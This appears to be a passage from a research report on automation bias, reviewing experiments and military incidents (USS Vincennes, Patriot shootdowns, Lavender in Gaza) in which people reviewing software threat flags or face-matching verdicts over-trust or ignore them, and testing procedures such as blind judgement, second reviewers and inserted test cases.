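| Participants | What they could check | Share of advice that was right | Response to advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students in the cockpit simulator | Reliable gauges | About 94% | Followed 65% of false prompts |
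| Students in the drone simulation | Memory of a brief image | No better than chance | Reversed 58% of identifications when the robot disagreed |
| West Point cadets | A partly hidden aircraft and a guide | About half | Followed about 8% of wrong advice |
| Australian trainees | The video itself | Half of the labels | No detectable effect |

The percentages are not directly comparable. The drone figure, for instance, covers only disagreements, and the closest equivalent for the cadets is the 10% estimated earlier. The gap is still large, probably in part because cadets and trainees could check the advice against what they saw, while the drone students could not. The public also seems to have yielded less often in the aircraft task than in the drone simulation, so military background does not explain the whole gap between the drone students and the cadets.

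But evidence on the screen does not always stop people from following a wrong prompt. The cockpit students followed most false prompts, although they had gauges to check and had been warned, like the Australian trainees, that the aid could make mistakes. The drone simulation also included a warning from the robot that it was fallible. Warnings may make people more careful, but they were not enough in those experiments.

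Training and high stakes are not enough to prevent automation bias either. Nearly all the pilots in the simulated engine fire acted on the false warning despite their training, and participants in the drone simulation yielded to the robot despite seeing pictures of civilians. The Israeli personnel became warier of the machine as expected civilian harm increased, so stakes can matter. But they were choosing between sources, whereas the pilots faced an alarm that seemed to require immediate action.

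Two other differences may matter more. The cockpit aid was almost always right, and the students using it had other tasks to do, while the cadets and trainees had only one thing to look at. Neither military experiment tested a reliable aid that failed only occasionally, the kind a unit would be most likely to keep using. Soldiers may be more careful than civilians with such an aid too, but these experiments give little reason to assume it. Researchers could test this by giving both groups the same aid, with the same rare errors, and other work to do at the same time.

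### Conditions these experiments left out

The participants did not have time to become tired. The median cadet finished the whole survey in 12 minutes, and the Australian session lasted about 20 minutes, including a questionnaire. Some trainees complained that even the 20-second clips were slow. Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues note that real battlefield situations can last for hours and recommend longer scenarios with more people, poorer visibility and less time to decide. Lushenko also acknowledges that his survey did not reproduce the anxiety and lack of sleep of a crisis.

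Participants also had few cases to review. Each cadet had 10 aircraft and each trainee had 12 clips, while a team of 20 that receives 1,000 flags a day has 50 for each reviewer. A reviewer who checks the first dozen flags carefully may be much less careful with the last. Reviewers with that many flags must also choose which ones to look at again, which participants in these experiments never had to do.

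The participants also had no commander waiting for an answer. A junior analyst may have to explain the delay after rejecting a flag, but may not have to explain anything after confirming one. Kahn and colleagues point out that a military could also order its staff to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants. The resulting errors would come from the organisation's procedures, even if each operator had sound judgement. They suggest studying this with teams in a laboratory. An experiment could compare teams whose leader rewards speed with teams whose leader rewards finding errors.

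Omission errors also remain untested. The cadets always gave their own answer before the AI gave its answer, so a missing alert could not lead them to overlook an aircraft. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge this limit. The Australian experiment did include clips without labels, but each showed one newcomer in plain view, and the trainees had no reason to take a missing label as a sign of safety. In a better test, soldiers would monitor a crowded street for an hour using software that correctly marked nearly every armed person, and then a gunman would appear unmarked. The researchers could compare how often these soldiers and others working without the software noticed him.

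## Experiments on face matching and the search for rare threats

Border staff compare faces with photographs and search X-ray images of luggage for weapons, and researchers have tested professionals on both tasks. Many passport officers judge unfamiliar faces no better than students do, and searchers are more likely to miss a threat when threats are rare. Software that offers its own judgment can correct these mistakes or introduce new ones.

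When a border officer compares a traveller with the photograph in their passport, a match is reassuring and a mismatch suggests an impostor. But a match is the threat flag when software compares the traveller's face with a watch list.

### Passport officers and examiners working alone

White, Kemp and colleagues (2014), in *Passport Officers' Errors in Face Matching*, asked passport-issuing officers to compare photographs with people who were physically present. The officers accepted 14% of the photographs that showed somebody else. In other tests, they did no better than students or the general population. Some officers were very accurate, but length of experience and training did not explain why. Mueller, Hancock and colleagues (2024), in *Automated face recognition assists with low‐prevalence face identity mismatches*, cite a German study in which passport officers outperformed novices,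 though officers with longer service tended to score lower.

Passport offices also use software that searches a database and lists the faces most similar to an applicant's. In *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software*, untrained participants made mistakes on more than half of such lists, which contained real passport photographs. Passport officers who checked about 60 lists a day at work did no better. The lists are difficult because the software selects look-alikes. If it includes the right face on 95% of lists and the officer picks that face out half the time, together they find the right face in only about 48% of searches.

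Facial examiners, who are specially trained to compare faces, generally do better. Even so, *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches* (Stewart and Kukucka, 2025) cites average error rates of around 30% for examiners in simulated searches, with wide differences between individuals.

### How a displayed verdict changes answers

In an early experiment, reported in *Human–Computer Interaction in Face Matching*, researchers showed participants pairs of faces with a verdict supposedly from an algorithm. The verdict was right for 60% of pairs, wrong for 20% and unresolved for the rest. Participants did better when the verdict was right and worse when it was wrong, even if the researchers had told them to ignore it.

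*Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition* (Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin, 2020) found that such labels also changed how similar two faces looked to 376 volunteers. The effect was the same whether volunteers were told the label came from a computer or a person. *COVID-19 masks increase the influence of face recognition algorithm decisions* (Barragan, Howard and colleagues, 2022) found that the effect was stronger when the faces had surgical masks on.

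*Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* (Hua, Hancock and Carragher, 2025) tested 129 Americans on pairs of faces, each shown for two, five or ten seconds. Participants first judged on their own whether the faces showed the same person. They then saw the answer of a simulated system, which they knew was right 92.3% of the time, and answered again. Their accuracy rose from 65.3% to 78.9%, but they would have scored 92.3% by copying the system every time.

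The table shows how often participants switched to the system's answer.

| Confidence in first answer | Switched when the system was right | Switched when the system was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Guess | 30% | 33% |
| Probably | 16% | 15% |
| Definitely | 7% | 7% |

Participants switched mostly when they were unsure, and about as often to wrong verdicts as to right ones. These percentages include pairs on which they already agreed with the system. The published totals imply that when participants disagreed with the system, they accepted about half of its right verdicts and about 40% of its wrong ones, so they could only slightly tell good advice from bad.

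The wrong verdicts were difficult to spot because the photographs disappeared before participants saw the verdict, and because the researchers had placed them on pairs that were hardest for a real algorithm to classify. An officer at a desk, however, can look again at the passport and the traveller.

The system improved accuracy most when participants had seen the faces for only two seconds. They did not accept significantly more of its errors at that viewing time, but they saw only two errors at each viewing time, so the experiment could easily have missed an increase.

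Mueller and colleagues made their test more like passport control. Only 10% of their 160 pairs were mismatches, and the verdicts came from a real face-recognition system that classified every pair correctly. One group of Londoners saw the system's similarity score, while another saw only "match" or "mismatch". Both groups improved by about the same amount, and no participant reached 100% accuracy.

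But those who saw only the verdict, which was "match" about nine times out of ten, became more inclined to answer "match" themselves. This tendency appeared within the first 40 pairs and affected even the answers they gave before seeing the verdict. At passport control, the same tendency would let impostors through.

Adding a score to the software's verdict may not prevent this. In *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming*, Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026) showed 75 people the verdict and the score together. The score made them more certain of their answers but no better at catching the software's mistakes.

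### The order of a candidate list

Fingerprint examiners often work from a list of prints that software has ranked by similarity. In *Impact of Human-Technology Cooperation and Distributed Cognition in Forensic Science*, Dror, Wertheim and colleagues (2012) gave 23 examiners 3,680 such lists as part of their normal casework, a total of 55,200 comparisons, and varied the position of the matching print. Examiners were more likely to wrongly identify a print as a match if it was near the top of the list, even when the correct print was further down. The correct print's position also affected how often they wrongly rejected it or called the comparison inconclusive.

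In an earlier report on the research, *Quantified Assessment of AFIS Contextual Information on Accuracy and Reliability*, Dror and Wertheim (2011) add that position mattered more when examiners spent less time on a comparison. The software's numerical scores made no difference.

Favouring the top of the list is usually sensible, because the software puts most true matches there. But it can lead to a false match when a close look-alike ranks first. A border reviewer reading a ranked list of possible watch-list matches could make the same mistake.

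In Stewart and Kukucka's experiment, 149 members of the public compared a robber's face with three candidates, none of whom was the robber. The researchers randomly assigned the candidates scores of 98, 90 and 84. Participants rated the candidate with the highest score as the most similar to the robber, at 4.2 out of 7, compared with 3.2 for the one with the lowest, but they chose the three about equally often. About three-quarters of participants chose somebody, so presenting a list of "possible matches" may have done more harm than the scores.

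In a separate task, participants most often chose the candidate whom the researchers described as having committed similar crimes. A border officer who sees a traveller's record beside a possible face match could be influenced in the same way.

The layout of a candidate list can also affect how often people choose the wrong face. In *Testing the effects of presentation modality and presence of similarity percentages*, Naser, Tessitore and colleagues (2026) had 180 untrained people use a replica of the Italian police's face-recognition system, which returns 50 candidates. When the person they were looking for was not on the list, participants wrongly chose someone from 28% of lists shown as a grid, compared with 41% of lists shown four faces at a time.

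Similarity percentages had no reliable effect overall. But among people who saw one face at a time, the rate of wrong choices on lists without the right person was 24% with no percentages, 44% with them, and 52% when the researchers told participants to ignore them. Each group had only 20 people, and the differences between layouts in the effect of percentages were not statistically significant.

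### Why people miss rare threats

People tend to miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which is known as the prevalence effect. In a laboratory study, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner had people search artificial images of luggage. The miss rate quadrupled when the share of images with a target fell from 50% to 1%, according to *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*. Face matching can produce a similar result. Mueller and colleagues cite an experiment in which people missed nearly 50% of mismatched pairs when these made up 10% of all pairs, compared with 25% when they made up half.

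Professionals also miss more targets when targets are rare. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, a paper on inserting test images to keep searchers alert, cites evidence of this effect in US airport screeners and trained radiologists. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* cites miss rates as high as 95% for baggage screeners and 30% for radiologists. Without a comparison at higher prevalence, these figures do not show how many of the misses were due to rarity.

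*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) provides the best overall estimate, combining 62 results from 29 publications. When targets were rare, searchers required much more evidence before reporting one. The average shift was very large, at 1.8 standard deviations. However, small studies tended to report bigger effects, and publication bias may have inflated the average. Rarity had no reliable effect on searchers' ability to tell targets from harmless objects. Professionals did not differ significantly from novices.

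Reviewers therefore have their own threshold, as the software does. Suppose each image gives the reviewer some amount of evidence of a threat. Harmless images average 0 and threats average 2, both with a standard deviation of 1, and the reviewer says "threat" whenever the evidence exceeds that threshold.

| Reviewer's threshold | Threats caught | Harmless images called threats |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84% | 16% |
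| 2 | 50% | 2.3% |
| 3.3 | 10% | 0.05% |

The reviewer sees equally well in every row. If the reviewer wants to make as few errors as possible, counting both kinds equally, the best threshold is:

threshold = d/2 + ln((1 − p)/p) / d

Here d is the gap between the two averages and p is the share of images that contain a threat. With d at 2, the threshold that minimises errors is 1 when half the images contain threats and 3.3 when 1% do. A reviewer using the threshold of 3.3 would dismiss nearly every image and miss 90% of the threats, which is a poor way to protect a border. If missing a threat is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, the best threshold when 1% of images contain threats is 1 again.

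Searchers also give up sooner when targets are rare. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* cites evidence that searchers look at fewer objects in each image. This may matter less when software has already put a box around the suspicious object, but it is a serious problem for an agent watching camera feeds without alerts.

Caruso and colleagues found a larger shift toward "no threat" answers when searchers learned after every image whether they had been right. They suggest that constant confirmation of these answers teaches people to expect no threats. Border staff tend to learn of their false alarms but not of the threats they dismissed, which could further raise their threshold for reporting a threat.

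People who get no feedback may do the opposite. Caruso and colleagues describe experiments in which participants sorted images one at a time and began to include milder cases in a category as it became rare. An officer who seldom meets a real threat might likewise start to treat ordinary nervousness as suspicious. In more realistic search tasks, however, removing feedback weakened or eliminated the usual shift but did not reliably produce the opposite one.

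### Rarity against the displayed verdict

A displayed threat flag encourages the reviewer to confirm it, while a history of false alarms encourages the reviewer to dismiss it. Researchers have not measured which influence is stronger in people who do this work.

In an experiment by Kokje and colleagues, 78 people in Germany judged whether pairs of faces matched. Each person saw three sets of 40 pairs, in which mismatches made up 50%, 10% or 5% of the pairs. Software also gave a verdict on each pair, which was wrong for three pairs in each set. For the set with 50% mismatches, the researchers' statistical model predicts that a typical participant would judge a typical pair correctly 92% of the time when the software was right and 71% when it was wrong. The 71% estimate is imprecise, with a plausible range of about 42% to 90%.

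Making mismatches rarer did not significantly affect overall accuracy or how much wrong verdicts misled participants, but it made them more inclined to answer "match". The experiment therefore gives clearer evidence of harm from wrong verdicts than from rare mismatches.

This experiment is a weak test of whether rarity makes people dismiss true flags. The set with 5% mismatches contained only two mismatched pairs, and the software wrongly called one of them a match, so each participant saw just one correctly flagged mismatch in that set. The sets also used different faces, so some sets may have been harder than others. Participants received no feedback, which may have weakened the effect of rarity.

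Recent research has added little evidence about border staff. The 2025 and 2026 face-matching experiments by Hua, Kokje, Naser, Stewart and their colleagues all tested students or members of the public. The two studies in which passport officers did no better than students are more than a decade old, and face-recognition software has improved greatly since. Mueller and colleagues call for tests with police and border officers, who know the harm a missed impostor can do and may be less inclined to answer "match".

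Until someone runs such tests, whether reviewers are more likely to accept a false match or dismiss a real threat probably depends on how rare threats are among the flags they see, not among all travellers. German passenger-data reviewers forwarded 41% of their cases in 2025, so they had little reason to expect each new match to be false. For them, accepting a wrong match may be the greater danger. Only 2% of alerts from the older sensors on the US border with Mexico led to an arrest. If real threats were about that rare among the alerts, agents may have been more likely to dismiss one, because people in laboratory searches miss many targets when targets are that rare.

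## Which changes to the review procedure have been tested

A good change to the review procedure makes reviewers confirm fewer wrong flags without making them reject many more correct ones. Few researchers have tested such changes on anything like a threat flag. The closest tests involve searching images for rare targets. Researchers have studied adding a second inspector to these searches, and airports routinely insert test cases into them. Most of the evidence on warnings, explanations and having reviewers record their own judgement before seeing the AI's comes from experiments in which people made mock medical diagnoses, judged invented criminal cases or tried to choose a healthier meal.

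### Judging before seeing the flag

Requiring reviewers to record their own judgement before they see the AI's means they have to examine the evidence without help. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024) tested this with 150 people in Spain, who read witness statements in three criminal cases and rated the probability of guilt as low, medium or high. A simulated AI assessed the first two cases correctly and the third wrongly. Half the participants gave their judgement before seeing its assessment, and half afterwards.

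In the third case, 66% of those who judged before seeing the wrong assessment were right, compared with 37% of those who saw it first. Most of this advantage disappeared once the people who had judged first saw the assessment and had to confirm or change it. At that step, 43% of them were right, compared with 34% of the other group, which was not a statistically significant difference. An experiment with 260 people and nine cases produced the same pattern.

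Of the 74 people who judged first, only 10 ended up agreeing with the AI's wrong answer, while 32 chose "medium", so the bad advice mainly made people unsure. A border officer who is unsure can ask a traveller a few more questions, but an air-defence crew still has to decide whether to fire.

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, measured how much such a delay hurts decisions when the advice is right. They analysed the answers of 199 American adults who looked at photographs of meals and picked which ingredient to replace to cut carbohydrates. A simulated AI gave the right advice 75% of the time. Some participants saw its suggestion and an explanation immediately. Others saw them only after making their own choice, waiting 30 seconds or clicking a button. These three methods worked about equally well, so the table combines their results.

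| | No AI | Suggestion shown at once | Suggestion held back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | n/a | 64% | 48% |
| Right ingredient over all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |

Delaying the AI's suggestion reduced over-trust but barely changed overall accuracy, so people must have done worse when the AI was right. The published averages imply that their accuracy on those questions fell from about 72% to 67%. If these rates held elsewhere, the delay would improve overall accuracy only where the AI was wrong more than about a fifth of the time. It would therefore help with passenger-screening software, most of whose flags are wrong, but not with a highly reliable aid.

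In the drone simulation and the face-matching test by Hua and colleagues, participants made their own judgment before seeing the advice, and many still gave up correct answers. These experiments had no comparison group that saw the advice first, so they do not show whether the order helped. Kokje and colleagues say face-matching researchers are still exploring this method.

Hiding the flag is also hard when reviewers see only flagged cases, because they know the software flagged each one. An agency would have to mix in unflagged cases. If it added one for every flag, a team with 1,000 flags a day would have under five minutes for each case instead of nearly ten, though it might also find some threats that the software had missed. The EDPS suggests that reviewers record a decision before they see the software's output, but only where time is not critical. It recommends this partly because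 the record helps an organisation detect automation bias.

### Showing the evidence or an explanation

An explanation gives the software's reasons for a flag, such as a ticket bought late and in cash. In the meal experiment, every participant who had AI advice could also see an explanation, so the results cannot show whether explanations helped or hurt.

Results from medicine on explanations are mixed. The EDPS describes an experiment in which 220 clinicians chose antidepressants for imaginary patients and chose less accurately when a wrong recommendation came with a simple explanation. The EDPS also cites research suggesting that well-designed explanations can reduce automation bias. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) cites a review of many experiments that found that explanations had no significant effect on how well people and AI performed together.

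One likely reason is that an explanation draws on the same data that led the software to make the mistake. If software takes a drilling rig for a rocket launcher because of its long tube, highlighting the tube explains the flag accurately but gives the reviewer no reason to doubt it, while a photograph of the site from the previous month might. The Israeli finding that more detail closed the gap in approval between intelligence from AI and intelligence from humans does not show whether detail helps reviewers catch mistakes.

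### Warnings and practice with failures

Vicente and Matute tested warnings in three experiments with a fictitious disease. Participants classified 60 tissue samples by whether dark or light cells were more common. A simulated AI gave correct advice on 50 samples and wrong advice on the other 10, which all had the same 60–40 mix of cells. The table shows how often participants misclassified those 10 samples.

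| Participants with AI advice | Warning | Errors with warning | Errors without warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 175 students | "20% wrong" | 13% | 29% |
| Same experiment | "80% correct" | 20% | 29% |
| 198 online adults | AI can be biased and make mistakes | 17% | 30% |
| 165 online adults | AI can be biased and make mistakes | 32% | 35% |

The general warning worked in one experiment but had no significant effect when the researchers repeated it. In the repeat, 78 other people classified the samples without AI advice and got only 4% of the same ones wrong. People who had the AI's help made eight times as many errors on these samples, even with a warning. The results of students who were told the AI was 80% correct did not differ significantly from those of either other group of students.

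The warnings did not noticeably lead people to reject correct advice. But most of the other samples were so easy that people hardly needed advice, so any such effect had little room to appear. The Australian trainee officers, who had also been warned, may have ignored correct labels along with wrong ones.

Students who received no information about accuracy followed the AI's bad advice most often, yet they later estimated that it was wrong 22% of the time, not far from the true 17%. Ignorance of the error rate was therefore not the main problem. The overall rate also didn't show that the AI failed every time on one kind of sample, which was more useful to know. An analyst might likewise learn more from hearing that the software confuses drilling rigs with launchers than that it is wrong one time in six.

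Reviewers could learn such patterns by practising on past failures. The EDPS recommends this and cites research in which seeing failures during training reduced automation bias. According to Vicente and Matute, some studies found that people who saw an AI fail early were less inclined to follow it, but a bad first impression can also make people too reluctant to use it. Training only on failures may therefore reduce over-trust by teaching people to reject everything. A fairer exercise would mix failures with successes and score reviewers on both.

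Kahn and colleagues say they cannot prove that training explains the West Point cadets' performance. Training on the software's failures also goes out of date when the software changes, and Maven's language models changed in 2026.

### Making reviewers give reasons

Having to justify a decision may prompt a reviewer to check again, but many procedures require reasons only from reviewers who disagree with the software's output. The EDPS notes that organisations may ask operators to explain why they reject an output. A tired reviewer can then avoid the extra work by confirming the output.

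RisCanvi, which estimates the risk that prisoners in Catalonia will reoffend, has a similar imbalance. Agudo and colleagues report that an official who changes its rating needs a second person's approval, and that officials disagree with it only 3.2% of the time. Only 18% of the prisoners it rated as high risk reoffended. The approval rule may not be the reason officials disagree so rarely, and they may have been right to accept most of the lower ratings. The EDPS describes pressure from local managers in Polish employment offices, some of whom discouraged or forbade staff from overriding software that sorted job seekers into categories.

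Requiring reasons for confirmations as well would remove the imbalance. If each explanation took two minutes, writing them would use about a fifth of the time available to the team with 1,000 flags a day. The evidence that this requirement would catch more errors is indirect. In the early cockpit experiment, for example, off-loading responsibility was linked to making errors. Busy reviewers might also paste in the same sentence every time.

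### A second reviewer

In the earlier example, the software produces 90 correct flags and 9,999 wrong ones, and the reviewer confirms 90% of the correct flags and 5% of the wrong ones. If a colleague with the same accuracy judges every flag independently, and the agency acts only when both confirm it, the chance that both confirm a given wrong flag is 5% of 5%, or 0.25%. The table compares this arrangement with one in which the colleague sees the first verdict and usually agrees, accepting 80% of the wrong confirmations and 98% of the correct ones.

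| Procedure | Threats confirmed | Harmless people confirmed | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 81 | 500 | 14% |
| Two independent reviewers, both must confirm | 73 | 25 | 74% |
| Colleague sees the first verdict, both must confirm | 79 | 400 | 17% |
| Two independent reviewers, either can confirm | 89 | 975 | 8% |

Requiring two independent confirmations clears 475 more harmless people than a single review but dismisses 8 more real threats. Telling one reviewer to be stricter would dismiss many more real threats for the same reduction in wrong confirmations. In the bell-curve model used earlier for image searches, a single reviewer strict enough to match the pair's 0.25% rate of confirming wrong flags would confirm only about 49 of the 90 correct ones, compared with 73 for the pair.

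Hiding the first verdict does not guarantee independence, because both reviewers may find the same evidence misleading. The general formula is:

share of wrong flags both confirm = share the first confirms × chance the second confirms those same flags

Suppose 400 of the wrong flags look so convincing that anyone would confirm them. Two reviewers working independently would then confirm at least 400 harmless people as threats, which is no better than when the second reviewer saw the first verdict. Giving the second reviewer different evidence would help more.

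*Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* (Cymek, 2024) tested adding a second inspector to a task resembling a search for rare threats. Participants looked for the letter E in 320 blurred, noisy images, a tenth of which contained one. People working alone found 40% of the targets. Cymek then paired the results of people who had worked separately and counted a target as found if either had marked it. The pairs found 71%, slightly more than the roughly 64% expected from two independent inspectors. They averaged 3.0 false alarms, compared with 1.6 for people working alone.

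In another experiment, second inspectors saw marks that they believed came from a partner. The marks were all correct until the last quarter of the images, when they stopped appearing. Second inspectors spent less time on each image than first inspectors did (7.0 seconds compared with 8.9). Even so, pairs found 67% of the targets in the last quarter, compared with 36% for people working alone.

This is encouraging evidence that a second inspector can catch missed threats even after seeing a colleague's marks. But none of the marks was on a harmless object, so the experiment could not show whether second inspectors would have removed a wrong mark. Howard and colleagues found that a person's verdict sways people as much as a computer's, which suggests that second inspectors might have left a wrong mark in place.

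Cymek's participants also had no other tasks. She summarises an earlier experiment on checking chemicals in which second inspectors did have other tasks, and they put much less effort into verification when they could see a reliable partner's verdicts. Pairs may gain even less when both partners monitor automation simultaneously. In one study she cites, each partner checked so much less that together they checked no more decisions than one person working alone.

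If both reviewers must agree to confirm a flag, the second reviewer needs to see only the 581 flags that the first confirmed, which adds about 6% to the number of reviews. But a second reviewer who receives only confirmed flags can infer the first reviewer's verdict. Mixing in the same number of rejected flags would hide that verdict and raise the extra work to about 12%. The EU has adopted a two-person check for some biometric identifications.

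### Inserted test cases

At many airports, software adds stored pictures of guns, knives or bombs to X-ray images of real bags, a method called threat image projection. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* explains that real threats are rare, so the method lets screeners see threats more often and gives them frequent feedback they would otherwise lack. Airports also use the results to measure screeners' performance.

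Suppose, in the same bell-curve model, that 100 of 10,000 images contain real threats and a screener tries to make as few errors as possible. The screener would catch 10 threats and raise 5 false alarms. If the airport then added 1,000 images with fictional threats, 10% of all images would contain a real or fictional threat. A screener who adjusted fully to the new rate would catch 46 of the real threats but raise 177 false alarms. The inserted threats make the screener more willing to report a threat, but no better at telling threats from harmless objects.

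An agency worried about over-trust would therefore need to insert wrong flags as well as real threats. It could then measure how often its reviewers confirm wrong flags, which the official European figures cannot show. If reviewers confirmed 5 of 100 inserted wrong flags, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 11%. If they confirmed 50 of 1,000, the range would narrow to between about 4% and 6.5%. Inserting 1,000 tests would have added only 0.4% to the German passenger-data office's cases in 2025. An agency could also measure omission errors by inserting threats that the software had not flagged.

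The test cases must look real, or reviewers may learn to recognise them and be careful only with those. A military version would also need a reliable way to withdraw fictional targets before they reached anyone who could fire on them.

### Correcting discriminatory recommendations

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether human overseers correct discriminatory advice, though in hiring and lending rather than military or border work. For *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 human-resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Participants chose one applicant for a job or loan from each of 12 pairs and earned money according to how one of the applicants they chose had performed in an earlier task.

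About a third of the professionals received no AI advice. Another third received recommendations from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality. The rest received them from a "generic" AI that used both, and which favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The researchers told this last group that relying on the AI might lead them to discriminate, and showed them how each characteristic affected an applicant's grade.

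The professionals were as likely to follow the generic AI as the fair one. Their choices favoured women without AI, showed no gender bias with the fair AI, and were biased against women with the generic AI, which also led to discrimination against Italian applicants. A warning and an explanation together therefore did not prevent the discriminatory advice from influencing decisions. They may have weakened its influence, but the study could not test this because no group used the generic AI without them.

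Gaudeul and colleagues interpret the results as algorithm aversion, because the professionals often ignored advice that would have earned most of them more money. Even when the AI graded one applicant two points higher, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Underused advice can still do harm, however, and the generic AI changed enough choices to reverse the gender bias.

The EU Policy Lab (2025), which summarised the experiment for the Commission, concluded that human oversight alone cannot prevent discrimination. In follow-up interviews with 13 of the professionals, interviewees put their company's interests above their own view of fairness and asked for clearer guidance on when to override the AI. An officer whose superiors want more refusals might give in to similar pressure.

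Another hiring experiment suggests one possible remedy for bias. Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, had 528 people screen résumés with simulated AI models that preferred applicants of particular races. HRD's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias*, a trade-press article on what appears to be the same experiment, reports a 13% fall in bias when participants first took a test designed to reveal their own unconscious prejudices, which leaves most of the bias in place. The professionals in the Commission's experiment also had to choose on the basis of a short table of characteristics, whereas a border officer can often question the traveller or ask for another document.

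## What military accidents and operations show

Crews in combat have both failed to use correct computer data and acted on wrong computer classifications, the two kinds of mistake that the experiments looked for. In 1988, the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner although the ship's combat system had recorded the plane's steady climb and civilian transponder code. In 2003, American Patriot batteries shot down a British jet and an American one after the software classified them as missiles. Official inquiries reconstructed these accidents in detail. There is much less public evidence on AI-assisted strikes in Gaza, Somalia and Iran, and it seldom shows whether reviewers trusted a machine too much or erred for another reason.

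### The USS Vincennes and Iran Air 655

On 3 July 1988, the Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf when Iran Air Flight 655 took off for Dubai from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iran's air force also used. The ship's Aegis system began tracking the Airbus almost immediately. About seven minutes after take-off, the crew fired two missiles at it, killing all 290 people on board.

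The US Navy's inquiry, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, compared the crew's statements with the data that the ship's computers had recorded.

| | What Aegis recorded | What the crew believed |
|---|---|---|
| Transponder | A civilian code | A military code that they associated with an Iranian F-14 fighter |
| Height | Climbing, to about 12,000 feet when the crew fired | Descending towards the ship |
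| Speed | About 380 knots | Accelerating, as if to attack |

The military code probably came from another aircraft on the ground. An operator seems to have left his equipment pointed at the airport after the airliner had flown on. He also missed the flight when he checked an airline timetable. The captain's large screens showed the plane as a symbol without its altitude. To find out whether it was climbing or diving, someone had to compare successive altitude readings on a small screen. The captain relied on what his crew called out.

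He decided to fire about 3 minutes and 40 seconds after first hearing of a possible threat, while also directing the gun battle. The crew broadcast radio warnings and got no answer. One officer suggested that the plane might be a commercial flight. The captain of a nearby frigate, the USS Sides, judged that the same aircraft was not a threat. The inquiry concluded that Aegis had worked as designed and that the crew, under stress and expecting an attack, had probably distorted the data without realising it.

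In their West Point paper, Kahn and colleagues use the case to illustrate algorithm aversion, writing that Aegis correctly identified an airliner and the crew rejected its output. In the inquiry's less clear-cut account, operators rather than the software labelled the plane an F-14, and hardly anyone looked at the readings that contradicted that label. The crew do not seem to have weighed the system's evidence and decided against it. The accident is better evidence that correct data is of little use if the person deciding has to search for it during a battle.

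### The Patriot shootdowns

On 23 March 2003, a Royal Air Force Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait when a Patriot battery's software classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. The crew's screen showed the symbol for such a missile coming towards them. They signalled the aircraft's transponder, which should have identified it as friendly, but got no reply, possibly because the transponder had failed. The battery's communications equipment had not yet arrived from the United States, so the crew could not compare the track with the wider air-defence picture.

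A British board of inquiry found that the crew had about one minute to decide whether to fire. They had been trained to fire early and trust the system, and had little practice in recognising false alarms. They fired, killing both airmen in the Tornado. The board thought the software would probably have reclassified the plane if the crew had waited, because the plane's flight path was about to change.

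Ten days later, a Patriot battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18 over Iraq, killing the pilot, after its software misidentified the jet as a ballistic missile. According to Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official, an officer told the crew to ready the launchers without meaning to order a shot, but the battery was in automatic mode and fired.

The Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, later criticised Patriot's heavy reliance on automation, which suited an attack by many missiles at once. In Iraq, Patriot units engaged nine ballistic missiles while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. If every sortie had passed a Patriot radar and the software had mistaken one in 10,000 for a missile, it would have flagged about four aircraft as missiles, alongside the nine real ones. At one mistake in 1,000, it would have flagged about 41 aircraft, and fewer than one in five missile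 flags would have been correct. Most sorties probably never came near a battery, so these figures are illustrative, but they show that air defence can have the same base-rate problem as border screening.

In their study of organisations, Kahn and colleagues describe the Army's use of Patriot as biased towards the system and the Navy's use of Aegis as biased towards the human. An order to trust Aegis might have saved the airliner, but the Tornado's crew died partly because soldiers trusted Patriot. In both cases, more evidence would have been a more useful remedy. A prominent height reading might have corrected the Vincennes crew's mistake, and a link to other radars might have corrected the Patriot crew's.

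The Patriot case also involved more than automation bias. The crew had no view of the sky, no reply from the aircraft and nobody to consult. If they had held fire against a real anti-radiation missile, they might have died. They trusted the software more than its performance justified, but they had almost no other information, and their army had taught them to trust it.

### Lavender, Gospel and the 20-second check

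In April 2024, the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham reported in +972 Magazine that the Israeli military had used a system called Lavender to mark as many as 37,000 Palestinians in Gaza as suspected militants. A related system, Gospel, recommended buildings to strike. Abraham's sources were six Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war. Some said they often spent only about 20 seconds on each person Lavender marked before approving a strike, mainly to confirm that the target was a man. They also said an early check of several hundred names had found the system wrong about 10% of the time.

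At 20 seconds each, one person could review 37,000 names in about 206 hours, or roughly five working weeks. If the 10% error rate held for the whole list, about 3,700 people on it were wrongly marked. Checking that the target was male would catch a woman marked by mistake, but not a male civil servant with the same name as a fighter or a man who had taken over a fighter's old phone.

The Israeli military denied using an AI system that identifies militants or predicts whether someone is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and said its rules required analysts to examine each target independently and verify that it was lawful. The denial is partly about terminology, because a database that ranks people by their resemblance to known fighters would produce threat flags whatever the military called it. Review records could show whether analysts made the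 independent checks.

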